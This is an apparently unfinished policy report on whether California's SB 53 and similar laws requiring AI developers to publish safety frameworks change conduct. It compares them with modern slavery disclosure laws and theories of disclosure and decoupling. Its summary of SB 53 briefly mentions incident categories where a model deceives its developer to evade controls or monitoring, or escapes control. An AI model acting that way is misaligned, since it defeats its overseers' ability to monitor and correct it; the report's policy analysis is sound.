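# Do mandatory self-reported safety frameworks change what AI developers do?

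## What the disclosure laws require and what counts as a change in conduct

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will identify, measure and limit catastrophic risks from its models. The major developers first published these documents voluntarily. On 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, began requiring the largest of them to do so. New York and Illinois have since passed very similar laws, and the European Union has a code of practice with the same purpose. In every case the developer writes its own framework. California has used the same approach since 2012 to require large retailers and manufacturers to publish what they do about forced labour in their supply chains, and the United Kingdom and Australia later adopted similar supply-chain laws.

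Outsiders cannot easily tell whether these duties change what companies do or only what they write, because the company that writes the statement also holds most of the evidence about its conduct. Anyone can read a framework that promises a safety test before each release, but the test logs, staff messages and minutes of the meeting that approved the release stay inside the company. If the company later reports that it ran the test, that report is also its own statement. Readers face much the same problem when a clothing retailer describes its inspections of factories abroad.

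### The duties in SB 53

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which applies to companies that train an AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The Act concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

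The Act requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which it considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the mitigations it applies, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model), its response to incidents, and the risks from using its own models internally. The Act sets no threshold, test or safeguard of its own, so two developers could set very different thresholds and both comply.

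The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The Act does not define a material modification or require a state body to approve one. It also does not forbid a developer from weakening a commitment, but the developer must explain the change publicly.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. A large frontier developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. Release means making the model available to third parties, so a model kept for the company's own use requires no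 public report. For internal use, the Act instead requires confidential summaries of risk assessments, which go to the California Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

Developers must send incident reports to the same office within 15 days of discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. From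 January 2027, the office must produce a yearly anonymous, aggregated report on the incidents it has reviewed.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large frontier developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must give their reasons and keep the unredacted text for five years.

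Only the state Attorney General can sue for penalties, and only against large frontier developers. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer. The Act does not specify how to count violations that continue over months.

### Publishing a framework and following it

The central clause of SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Publishing and complying are separate duties, including in the penalty clause. A developer that publishes a thorough framework and then skips a test promised in it has met the duty to publish but broken the duty to comply. Summaries of the Act can obscure this distinction. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance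 Frameworks* (2026) omits failure to follow one's own framework from its list of penalties, although the statute expressly names it.

This duty places SB 53 between a disclosure-only law and a due-diligence law. A disclosure-only law requires an organisation only to report what it does about a risk, while a due-diligence law requires it to look for the harm and act on it. SB 53 makes a developer's own promises legally binding, but lets the developer decide what to promise and when to revise it.

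The Act contains no audit or inspection clause, so neither the state nor an outside evaluator has to routinely verify what developers disclose. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the Act does not require it to review frameworks or transparency reports. A developer must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but it can report that they were not involved at all. Any power the Attorney General has to demand internal records comes from other law. In practice, a case would probably have to begin with an incident, a press investigation, a report from an employee or a contradiction between public documents.

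Under SB 53, employees come closest to being inspectors because they can see internal records. The Act forbids retaliation against "covered employees" who report a violation or a specific and substantial danger, and large frontier developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Covered employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer outside the safety staff who notices a skipped test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which SB 53 leaves in place.

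Senator Scott Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, contained a section on third-party audits, but SB 53 does not. In July 2025 Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented SB 53 as building on the "trust, but verify" approach of a working group that the governor had convened. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reported Wiener's prediction that audit provisions could return under the next governor. The current governor signed two bills in 2026 that create a framework for independent AI audits and a state registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The CBS report describes standards for audits and auditors but mentions no duty on frontier developers to commission an audit.

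### Other laws of the same design

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of SB 53 word for word, but it requires the framework to describe the ten subjects "in detail". It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and add reporting requirements without new legislation. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes further by requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance.

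The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Signing it gives providers of the most capable models a way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, which apply whether or not they sign. Signatories send their frameworks and model reports to a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office.

| Law | Who reports | Compulsory content | Who checks | Sanction |
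|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Developers above 10^26 operations; fullest duties above $500 million revenue | Framework on ten subjects, release reports, incident reports within 15 days, summaries of internal-use risk | No routine check; a state office reviews incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation, including failure to follow the framework |
| RAISE Act, New York | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Same ten subjects "in detail"; incident reports within 72 hours; statement of ownership and contacts | A dedicated office reviews incident reports and can write rules; no audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation |
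| SB 315, Illinois | Same thresholds | Same ten subjects; incident reports within 72 hours; statement of ownership and contacts | Independent auditor, yearly from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation |
| EU Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models that sign | Safety and security framework and model reports, sent to the AI Office | AI Office, which can request documents and evaluate models | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
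| Transparency in Supply Chains Act 2010, California | Retailers and manufacturers with worldwide receipts above $100 million | Extent, "if any", of efforts on five topics | No routine check | Injunction |
| Modern Slavery Act 2015, section 54, UK | Businesses with turnover of about £36 million or more | Steps taken during the year, or a statement that there were none | No routine check | Injunction |
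| Modern Slavery Act 2018, Australia | Entities with revenue of at least A$100 million | Seven criteria, including risks, actions and how the entity assesses their effectiveness | Minister keeps a public register and can request an explanation or a remedy | Public naming |

Published summaries disagree about when the Illinois duties begin, but the signed text settles most of the dates. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers need a disclosure statement on file from that day. The framework duty begins on 1 January 2028. The audit duty begins on the same day, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. The clauses on transparency reports and incident reports carry no date of their own, so on a plain reading they apply from 2027. On that reading, a 2027 transparency report must summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois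 will not yet require, though a developer that already has a California framework can use that one. Among the summaries, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the state disclosure statement and the whistleblower rules in 2027 and the framework and audit in 2028. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) places transparency reporting in 2028 as well, and the Daily Herald reported during the bill's passage that lawmakers had moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028.

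The modern slavery laws require less. Under section 54 of the UK Act, a company's yearly modern slavery statement may simply say that it took no steps. The government's explanatory notes to the *Modern Slavery Act 2015* confirm that section 54 requires no particular action beyond preparing the statement. The company's board must approve the statement and a director must sign it. Regulations set the turnover threshold for this duty at £36 million, as Osborne Clarke's *UK Immigration and Asylum Bill transforms modern slavery reporting by businesses* (2026) notes. The government can seek an injunction against a company that publishes nothing, but DLA Piper (2026) found that there had never been any enforcement action. A bill introduced in June 2026 would make the statement's content compulsory and add fines.

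California's supply chain law similarly requires companies to disclose what they do on five topics: verification of supply chains, audits of suppliers, certification by suppliers, internal accountability and training. According to the California Attorney General's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, a company that does nothing on a topic must still post a disclosure saying so. A company that reports supplier audits must also specify if they were not independent and unannounced, which is stricter than anything in SB 53.

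Australia's law prescribes more content, but its remedy is weaker than the list of criteria might suggest. The minister may ask a company that breaks the reporting rules to explain or remedy the failure, and may publish the company's name if it does not comply. Under the 2018 Act, as in force in November 2024, a company fails to comply with such a request only if it gives no explanation or takes no remedial action at all within the time allowed, so even a poor explanation is enough to avoid being named. The Act also bars the Anti-Slavery Commissioner from investigating individual cases. Australia has since announced a plan to make failing to prevent modern slavery a criminal offence, with a defence for companies that took "reasonable steps". That would amount to a due-diligence law because, as Travers Smith's *Modern Slavery Act* observes, the defence implies a duty to look for modern slavery.

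The older laws have no inspector, so they depend on outsiders reading the statements and reacting. The California Attorney General told consumers to use "their voices and wallets". *Effectiveness of Section 54 of the Modern Slavery Act*, by Hsin and Pietropaoli, reports that British lawmakers likewise expected consumers and civil society organisations to hold big businesses to account. Such stakeholder pressure, which can also come from investors, employees, journalists and regulators, is the main way an unchecked statement could affect conduct.

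### Four levels of effect

A disclosure law can affect a developer's published text, internal procedures, and decisions, as well as the harm its models cause. For example, a developer might change the text of its framework by adding a promise to test whether each model can help someone make biological weapons. If the developer hires specialists and gives them two weeks with each model before release, its procedures have changed. If the specialists find a problem and managers postpone the release until a safeguard works, the law has affected a decision. Harm falls only if the delay or the safeguard stops someone who would have used the model to build a weapon.

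Changes in text are the easiest to study. A researcher can collect frameworks or modern slavery statements from before and after a law, score them against fixed criteria, and compare companies the law covers with companies it does not. For AI, it is still uncertain whether the law caused a change. According to the legislature's findings in SB 53, the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, though not consistently, so a framework that exists in 2026 might have existed without the statute. A new section on internal use that appeared in several developers' frameworks shortly before the duty began would be better evidence of the law's effect.

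A published document is not enough to show that a developer has changed its procedures. Useful evidence includes staffing and budgets, test logs, training records, contracts with evaluators or suppliers, and accounts from employees or auditors who saw the work. A procedure can also exist without influencing anything, a gap between policy and practice that organisational sociologists call decoupling. For example, if a safety committee meets before every release but has never altered one, the procedure is real but is weak evidence that the developer's conduct has changed.

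A company has to give something up when it changes its decisions. A developer might delay or withhold a model, restrict access to it, or decline to use it internally. A retailer might drop a supplier, or pay more so that the supplier can stop using bonded workers. Crediting a law with such a decision requires some reason to think the company would otherwise have chosen differently. That reason could come from internal documents that cite the legal duty, a change in timing that coincides with the law, or a comparison with similar companies outside the law's scope. Public announcements are a biased sample of these decisions because companies have more reason to publicize a release they delayed for safety than a warning they overrode.

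Legislators ultimately care about harm, but harm from AI is nearly unobservable over the relevant period. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic incident were 1 per cent a year and a law cut it in half. The probability of ten years without an incident would be about 90 per cent without the law and 95 per cent with it, so a decade without one would be almost no evidence of whether the law worked. Researchers would have to count near misses instead, such as models that evade monitoring, but a reporting duty can raise the number of recorded incidents while the true number falls.

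Economists use the term "real effect" for a change in an organisation's operations or their results, as distinct from its reports. By that standard, a change in procedures is the least that counts as a change in conduct, and a longer framework alone does not qualify. A change in decisions is stronger evidence because decisions are harder to change just for show.

### Supply chains and AI developers compared

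Evidence on the AI laws covers less than a year, so this report looks at modern slavery statements. These closely resemble AI safety frameworks in the respects that matter most for an unchecked document. In both, a company describes its own handling of a harm that falls mainly on other people, and readers cannot observe the conduct it describes. The state receives or hosts the document, or leaves it on the company's website, and does not routinely check it against the facts. California's Attorney General enforces both the state's AI law and its modern slavery law.

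The AI laws cover far fewer companies than the supply chain laws. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Modern Slavery Act* (2021) counted 16,000 UK statements over five years, far more than campaigners or journalists could read closely. Only a handful of companies are large frontier developers, so a few specialists can read every framework and revision. The small number ought to strengthen outside scrutiny, but it also makes the laws' effects harder to measure. Studies of supply chain laws can compare hundreds of firms above and below a revenue threshold. The large AI developers came under SB 53 together, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, so almost no comparable developer remains outside them to serve as a control.

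AI developers are also closer to the potential harm than retailers are. Forced labour usually occurs at a supplier's supplier, in another country, and a retailer may not know about it. An AI developer trains the model, runs the tests and controls the release, so it has less excuse for not knowing about a problem and can act on what it finds without having to persuade a chain of contractors. Its control is still incomplete, because harm may depend on a malicious user or on behaviour that no test revealed.

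The harm that supply chain laws target is easier to measure than the harm that AI laws target. Forced labour is hidden, but it exists now, and an inspector who reaches the right workplace can find it and count the people affected. Catastrophic harm from AI mostly hasn't happened yet, so developers measure capabilities and safeguards instead, and there is dispute over how well those measurements predict harm. A researcher can therefore study whether a slavery law reduced slavery, but for now can study only whether an AI law changed developers' precautions.

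The largest legal difference is that SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow their own frameworks. A developer that ignores its framework violates the law and faces a financial penalty, whereas a British company does not violate section 54 merely by ignoring its modern slavery statement. The duty to follow the framework also gives a developer's lawyers a reason to prefer promises that are hard to break. If modern slavery statements turn out to have changed little, that would be strong evidence against the idea that publication alone alters conduct. It would be weaker evidence against a law that makes published promises enforceable, provided someone outside the company can discover that a promise was broken.

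## Why an unchecked statement might or might not change behaviour

A duty to publish a statement can change behaviour only if the document somehow influences the people who make decisions. Readers may react to it, managers may learn something while preparing it, executives may fear blame for signing it, or prosecutors may enforce its promises. Economists and sociologists have studied these mechanisms, mostly in other industries, and disagree about how often they work.

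### How a statement could influence a company

The supply chain laws rely mainly on readers to act on what companies disclose, and SB 53 relies on them too. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit*, an essay critical of the Act, sets out the theory that once information is public, investors and customers leave careless companies, shareholders and campaigners demand reform, and concern for reputation makes companies comply even without aggressive enforcement. This fails if readers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, or if they can but have little reason to act. A business that buys an AI coding tool would bear almost none of the harm from a biological attack planned with the same model, so it may choose on price and quality alone. The essay doubts the theory because financial disclosure rules did not prevent the 2008 crash and nutrition labels have not solved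 obesity. Those examples show that disclosure can be insufficient to end a harm, but it can still reduce it.

A company may also learn from the work of reporting. Somebody at the developer has to assess the risks of using a model internally before summarising them, and the result may surprise the managers. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, treat a disclosure rule with this purpose as a basic way of regulating how a company is managed. The rule can work even if nobody reads the document, but the people who prepare it must do new analysis and be able to reach the people who decide. The company learns nothing if its legal department can write the framework from existing material.

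A director who must sign a modern slavery statement has a reason to ask staff for evidence first. That incentive disappears if the director faces no personal consequence for a false statement or can plausibly plead ignorance. SB 53 penalises the company rather than its executives, so they answer mainly to their own board and to public opinion.

Finally, the state can enforce a published promise, as SB 53 allows. This can change behaviour only if the promise is specific enough to break, someone outside the company can find out that it was broken, the penalty exceeds what the company saves by breaking it, and the company cannot easily escape the promise by rewriting it.

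### Why silence can reveal the truth

Economic theory gives grounds for optimism. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing or make a vague claim, but may not lie, and buyers can count the apples after the sale at no cost.

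Suppose the seller says, "There are at least six apples in the box." If there were seven, the seller could have said "at least seven" and charged more, so buyers conclude that there are exactly six. If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even one apple would have mentioned it. Any seller with something in the box therefore does best to state the exact number. Economists call this unravelling. The sellers with the best goods say what they have, those just below them must then do the same so that buyers don't assume their goods are worse than they are, and so on down to the bottom.

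Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but cannot misreport it. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything relevant to the purchase.

This argument fails for safety frameworks in several ways. If it held for AI developers, careful ones would publish their test results to distinguish themselves, and readers would assume the worst about the rest. A ban on false statements would then be enough, and a law compelling disclosure would not be useful.

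The most important reason an unchecked statement might not change behaviour is that readers cannot verify its claims. One developer may spend two months testing a model for dangerous capabilities and another may spend an afternoon, yet both can write that they test rigorously before release. Readers then have to treat the two alike, and the careful developer gets no reward for its extra testing. Grossman calls this the "lemons problem", after used cars whose defects buyers cannot see. Vague wording makes claims even harder to verify. A patient cannot check a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because the claim does not specify what "best" means.

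Readers also may not know what the company knows. Milgrom acknowledged that his result assumes an extreme form of verification, in which the buyer can check even a statement such as "I have reported everything I know." *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* examines a seller whose product test is sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, and buyers cannot tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one. Similarly, a developer that publishes nothing about a model's ability to help with cyberattacks may have found a problem, got an unclear result, or never tested for it.

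Limited attention is a further obstacle. In a variation of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the salesman's data. In one equilibrium (a set of strategies from which neither side gains by departing), the salesman always reports the most favourable data, up to that limit. The buyer expects this and assumes that the omitted data are no better than the worst item reported, but still does not learn how bad they are. SB 53 leaves developers the same kind of choice about what to include, because it requires summaries of risk assessments rather than the assessments themselves.

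Grossman also considered what a seller can do when quality is too hard to describe or verify. A carmaker that cannot prove its engines are well built can promise to pay for breakdowns, and buyers with a full warranty don't need to know the quality. An AI developer could similarly promise to pay for any catastrophe its model caused, but the promise would be hard to make credible because the damage could exceed everything the company owns. SB 53 instead holds the developer accountable for following its own procedures, and outsiders can rarely observe whether it does.

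### Why a threat can make companies say less

*Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) examines what happens when somebody investigates selective reporting. It defines greenwash as publishing good news about a company's environmental or social performance while withholding the bad, so the published statements are true.

One example is an American programme in which electric utilities could voluntarily report reductions in greenhouse gases. Between 1995 and 2003, participants reported reductions while their emissions rose, and utilities outside the programme cut theirs. The rules let a utility report its successful projects without giving a company-wide total, so accurate reports could still mislead. The comparison does not prove that reporting made participants pollute more, because utilities chose whether to join.

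In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a company has two activities, each of which succeeds with probability *r*. When reporting, the manager knows each activity's outcome with probability *θ*. The manager can stay silent but cannot lie. If the company reports one success and says nothing about the other activity, an activist investigates. With probability *α*, the activist proves that the manager hid a failure and imposes a cost *P* through a boycott or a publicity campaign. The expected penalty for greenwash is therefore *αP*, and the most the company could gain is the difference in market value between a success and a failure.

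A manager who knows of one success and one failure can greenwash by reporting only the success. With no penalty, the manager always does this. Once the expected penalty reaches the maximum gain from greenwash, the manager never does, but may report either both outcomes or neither.

Whether a company reports its results depends on what outsiders already believe. A company with a good reputation gains little by announcing a success and would lose a lot by admitting a failure, so it reports neither. The reverse holds for a company with a poor reputation, which reports both. A company goes silent when its chance of success exceeds *r* = 1/(2 − *θ*), where *θ* is the probability that managers know the outcome. If they know it half the time, the threshold is about 67 per cent. If they know it 90 per cent of the time, the threshold rises to about 91 per cent. A company with an 80 per cent chance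 of success would therefore report nothing in the first case and both successes and failures in the second.

In the model, more pressure always reduces greenwash, but it makes some companies "clam up". These tend to be companies with good prospects and poor internal information. When a company has better internal information, its silence is harder to excuse, because outsiders are surer that the manager knows the answer. Lyon and Maxwell use this to argue for public policies that encourage companies to adopt environmental management systems, which measure a company's impacts. In their model, managers gain nothing from installing such a system, and they would rather not have one if there is a failure to hide.

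SB 53 partly follows that advice. It requires large frontier developers to assess catastrophic risk, which makes ignorance a less believable excuse. It also requires them to cover ten subjects, so they can't stay completely silent. A developer can still say very little by replacing specific promises with general ones. The model suggests that well-regarded developers would have the strongest reason to do this as scrutiny grows, because a contradiction would hurt them more than another promise would help.

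Lyon and Maxwell's model does not show whether pressure would also make a developer safer. They studied what companies disclose and left the choice of environmental projects to later research. The activist in their model punishes concealment, so a company that openly reports two failures is not punished.

### What it takes to deter a broken promise

Whether a company keeps an enforceable promise can be written as a comparison of costs. Let *G* be what the company gains by departing from its framework, *p* the chance that someone detects the departure and proves it, *F* the fine and *R* the loss from damage to its reputation. A company that weighs only money departs from its framework if

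*G* > *p*(*F* + *R*).

Suppose a hypothetical developer has revenue of $17 billion a quarter, or about $185 million a day. Keeping one promise costs it 1 per cent of a day's revenue, or $1.85 million, and breaking the promise has a one in five chance of being detected. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, so the expected fine is at most $200,000. To deter the developer from breaking the promise, the reputational loss if it is caught must exceed $8.25 million, because 0.2 × ($1 million + $8.25 million) equals $1.85 million.

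If the company's lawyers replaced "we will run this test before every release" with "we will conduct appropriate testing", fewer departures would be provable, and *p* might fall to 0.05. The reputational loss would have to exceed $36 million. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the chance of detection under SB 53.

In this example, a fine for a single violation could not deter the departure even if detection were certain, since the $1 million fine is less than the $1.85 million gain. Most of the deterrence has to come from reputational loss unless courts count the same conduct as many violations. If they counted it as ten, the expected fine at *p* = 0.2 would be $2 million, which would be enough on its own. At *p* = 0.05, it would take 38 violations. The gain may also be much larger than the cost of a test. If skipping a safeguard let the company keep one full day's revenue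 that it would otherwise lose, the reputational loss would have to exceed $924 million at *p* = 0.2.

The formula leaves out a developer's option to weaken a promise it finds too burdensome by changing the framework and publishing a justification. A developer will do this whenever the embarrassment would harm it less than either keeping the promise or breaking it. Higher fines could therefore lead to weaker frameworks instead of better compliance, unless investors, customers or journalists notice the revision and react.

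The formula also treats the company as a single calculating person. A safety researcher may refuse to approve skipping a test, whatever the expected fine, and a product manager may skip it without knowing that the framework promised it.

### Ceremony, decoupling and vague law

Sociologists who study organisations start from that second problem. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations often adopt formal structures because society regards them as proper, whether or not they help with the work. A company with a safety committee, a risk officer and a written policy looks responsible, which brings it legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival. Looking proper can conflict with getting the work done, so the organisation keeps its formal structures separate from its daily work and avoids inspecting itself too closely. This can happen without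 anyone lying or calculating the odds of a fine, and staff may sincerely believe in a policy that has little influence on what they do.

This separation is called decoupling. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). In policy–practice decoupling, the organisation does not do what its policy says. For example, an AI developer's framework might require a test for biological weapons risk, but the release team might skip it. In means–ends decoupling, the organisation follows its policy, but the policy does little for its stated purpose. The developer might run every promised test, but the tests might fail to detect the dangerous capability. Bromley and Powell argued that means–ends decoupling becomes more common as outsiders demand more accountability, because organisations can no longer openly ignore their policies.

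SB 53's duty to comply addresses only policy–practice decoupling, in which a developer doesn't do what its framework says. A developer can meet this duty by following an ineffective framework. Better enforcement could therefore raise compliance without reducing catastrophic risk, and researchers who measured only compliance would count that as success.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how employers responded to American civil rights law, which prohibited discrimination at work without specifying what employers had to do about it. They created anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argued that courts gradually came to treat the presence of these structures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked, and that employers had therefore helped to define what the law required of them.

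The same could happen with frontier AI. Stanford Law School's essay points out that SB 53 does not define an adequate risk assessment. If a court had to decide whether a statement was reasonable under the Act's good-faith exemption, it might well look at what other developers do, and developers set those practices themselves. *Modern Slavery in Global Supply Chains* (Hess, 2021) says one problem with transparency laws is that businesses define what counts as compliance. It also argues that companies produce disclosures as an end in themselves, disconnected from their operations.

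### The case for making companies plan

Coglianese and Lazer give reasons for more optimism. Governments usually regulate by prescribing a technology or by setting a required result. Prescribing a technology works badly when companies differ greatly or change quickly, and setting a result works badly when the result is hard to measure. Where both problems occur, Coglianese and Lazer recommend management-based regulation, which requires each company to analyse its own hazards, write a plan to control them and, in most versions, carry it out. Frontier AI has both problems, because models change within months and the harm to be prevented includes catastrophes that have not yet happened and so cannot be measured.

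Companies know their own operations better than an inspector does, but may not look for hazards if the search costs more than they expect to gain. A duty to plan forces them to look, and some of what they find may be worth fixing for their own benefit. A Massachusetts law required companies that used large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less. The plans were not public, and companies did not have to carry them out. In one survey, about 80 per cent of facilities still reported implementing at least some of the projects they had identified.

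That result comes from the companies' own reports, and the statewide figures are harder to interpret. Massachusetts attributed part of a 41 per cent fall in toxic chemical use between 1990 and 1999 to the law. The state's toxic emissions also fell faster than the national average, but so did those of many other New England states that had no comparable programme.

American food safety rules also required companies to implement their plans. From the late 1990s, meat and poultry plants had to identify the points where contamination could enter, set limits, monitor them and correct failures. Salmonella later became about 10 to 60 per cent less common, depending on the type of meat. The plans may not explain the whole decline, because the Department of Agriculture also did its own sampling and set bacterial limits. Many of the plans were also poor. When the department examined 47 plants closely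 in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, usually because the hazard analysis was incomplete.

Coglianese and Lazer also explain how a duty to implement can discourage honest planning. If a company sees a 10 per cent chance that an analysis will reveal a saving of $1 million, the analysis is worth $100,000 on average. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that it will reveal a hazard that the regulator makes the company spend $2 million to fix, the analysis has an expected net cost of $100,000. A company with a choice would not do it, and a company required to do it has a reason to do it superficially or hide what it finds. A planning law depends most on insiders reporting the hazards that only they can recognise, but these are also the easiest for them to leave out.

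For this reason the authors expect most management-based rules to need government enforcement of both the planning and the implementation. SB 53 requires both but provides for no routine inspection of either. Even the successes they describe had more oversight, with inspectors continuously present in the meat plants and a state-authorised planner required to certify each Massachusetts plan. These cases suggest that compulsory planning can improve results, but they are weaker evidence that unchecked planning can. Coglianese and Nash later concluded in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* (2005) that such strategies can help but are not reliable enough to be the main means of environmental protection.

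### Observations that would separate the accounts

Conduct that the public cannot see is the clearest test of whether planning alone changes what developers do. SB 53 requires developers to send a state office confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. If preparing these summaries led a developer to restrict its own use of a model, public reaction could not be the reason. Managers might have acted because of what they learned or because they were concerned about the state office, and internal records might show which. If developers improved only the practices they publicise, such as hiring well-known outside evaluators, that would strengthen the explanation based on reputation.

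Changes in the frameworks' wording provide another test of these theories. If the unravelling argument is right, frameworks should become more specific as careful developers try to distinguish themselves. Lyon and Maxwell's model implies that some developers will say less as scrutiny increases, starting with well-regarded ones that know little about their own risks. If Edelman's account is right, frameworks should converge on similar committees and procedures, and officials should begin to cite those procedures as proof of compliance. Frameworks could also converge because developers have discovered what works, so a researcher would need to know whether anyone had tested the procedures.

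The kind of revision a developer leaves unannounced can also help show why it was left out. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, contrasts decoupling with structural secrecy, a term the sociologist Diane Vaughan used to explain the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Structural secrecy arises because specialists each see only part of an organisation's work. It would make a developer's list of changes incomplete, but no more likely to omit unfavourable changes than favourable ones. Decoupling implies that the list will omit unfavourable changes more often, and Zhu found this pattern in AI frameworks. The pattern is evidence against structural secrecy as the whole explanation, but it does not prove that the developers' conduct differs from their text, because a deliberate attempt to avoid criticism would produce the same pattern.

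A developer's response to a failed safety test would be the most informative evidence of whether its framework changes what it does. If planning and enforceable promises influence decisions, we would expect some failed tests to lead to delays, extra safeguards or cancelled releases, even when these are expensive and no outsider knows about the result. If the framework is mainly ceremonial, we would expect releases to stay on schedule and the developer to reinterpret the test or revise the threshold more often after seeing the result. Telling these cases apart requires dated test results and minutes of release decisions, which the developer holds.

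## What companies wrote under modern slavery laws

Researchers who study modern slavery laws rarely see a company's internal records either, so most of them score its published statements against a list of what a careful company could report. Most statements score badly. A low score shows that a company reported little. It also suggests that the company did little if the missing items are activities it would have wanted to publicise, but not if they are ones it had good reason to keep quiet about.

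### Scoring the statements

One of the most detailed studies looked at companies that sell to the British government, which has more influence over them than a shopper has over a retailer. *Transparency in Supply Chains (TISC)*, by Pinnington, Meehan and Benstead, summarises their analysis of 190 statements, 95 of which they also covered in an academic paper. They selected the 95 from 130 suppliers, keeping those whose statements were easy to find from the company's website. Some of the other 35 may have published nothing, so the results probably make government suppliers as a group look better than they are.

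Two researchers scored the 95 statements using a framework from the Ethical Trading Initiative, an alliance of businesses and non-governmental organisations. The framework has 42 criteria under the six topics in the government's guidance: company structure, policies, risk assessment, due diligence, measures of effectiveness, and training. A Level 1 statement gives the basic information requested in the guidance. Levels 2 and 3 require signs that the company is genuinely trying to understand and manage its risks.

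Most companies reached Level 1 on structure and policies. More than 30 per cent fell short of it on each of the other four topics, and only about a third reached it on measures of effectiveness. Very few reached Level 2 on any topic, and none did so on all six. Vodafone came closest, reaching Level 2 or better on four. It described a three-stage process for choosing suppliers and surveys that asked workers about their hours and overtime, which often point to other abuses. The researchers also rated each statement's general openness on a five-point scale from "none" to "good". They rated 80 of the 95 statements "none" and nine "very little".

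These scores involve a lot of judgement. After practising together, the two researchers scored separate batches of 50 and 45 statements, so they could compare their overall scoring patterns but not their scores for the same statement. Their patterns differed on due diligence and training, where many statements were on the border of Level 1. That may be why training was among the weaker topics in these 95 statements but among the stronger ones in the full set of 190. The exact share of companies that passed Level 1 on these topics is therefore uncertain, but these borderline cases cannot explain why so few companies reached Level 2.

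In the full set, fewer than half the companies reached the basic level on risk assessment, due diligence and measures of effectiveness. Companies did best on topics they could write about using information they already had, such as their own structure and policies. Finding out which factories supply their suppliers costs money and may uncover problems.

The statements also resembled one another. Pinnington and colleagues concluded that companies were following each other's reporting standards and settling on a norm well below what the law was meant to achieve. The government's guidance could explain why companies used similar headings, but not why they left out the same things. Edelman's account of vague law predicts this kind of convergence. Companies probably did not converge on these practices because they worked, since most did not report measuring whether they did.

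Birkey and colleagues (2018) similarly found that retailers' responses to California's supply chain law were symbolic rather than substantive. In this literature, a substantive statement describes concrete actions, and a symbolic one only tries to influence what readers think of the company. The distinction concerns the text, so a detailed account of a factory inspection counts as substantive even if the inspector missed the forced labour. Readers also cannot confirm that the inspection took place.

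### Why discovery was the weak point

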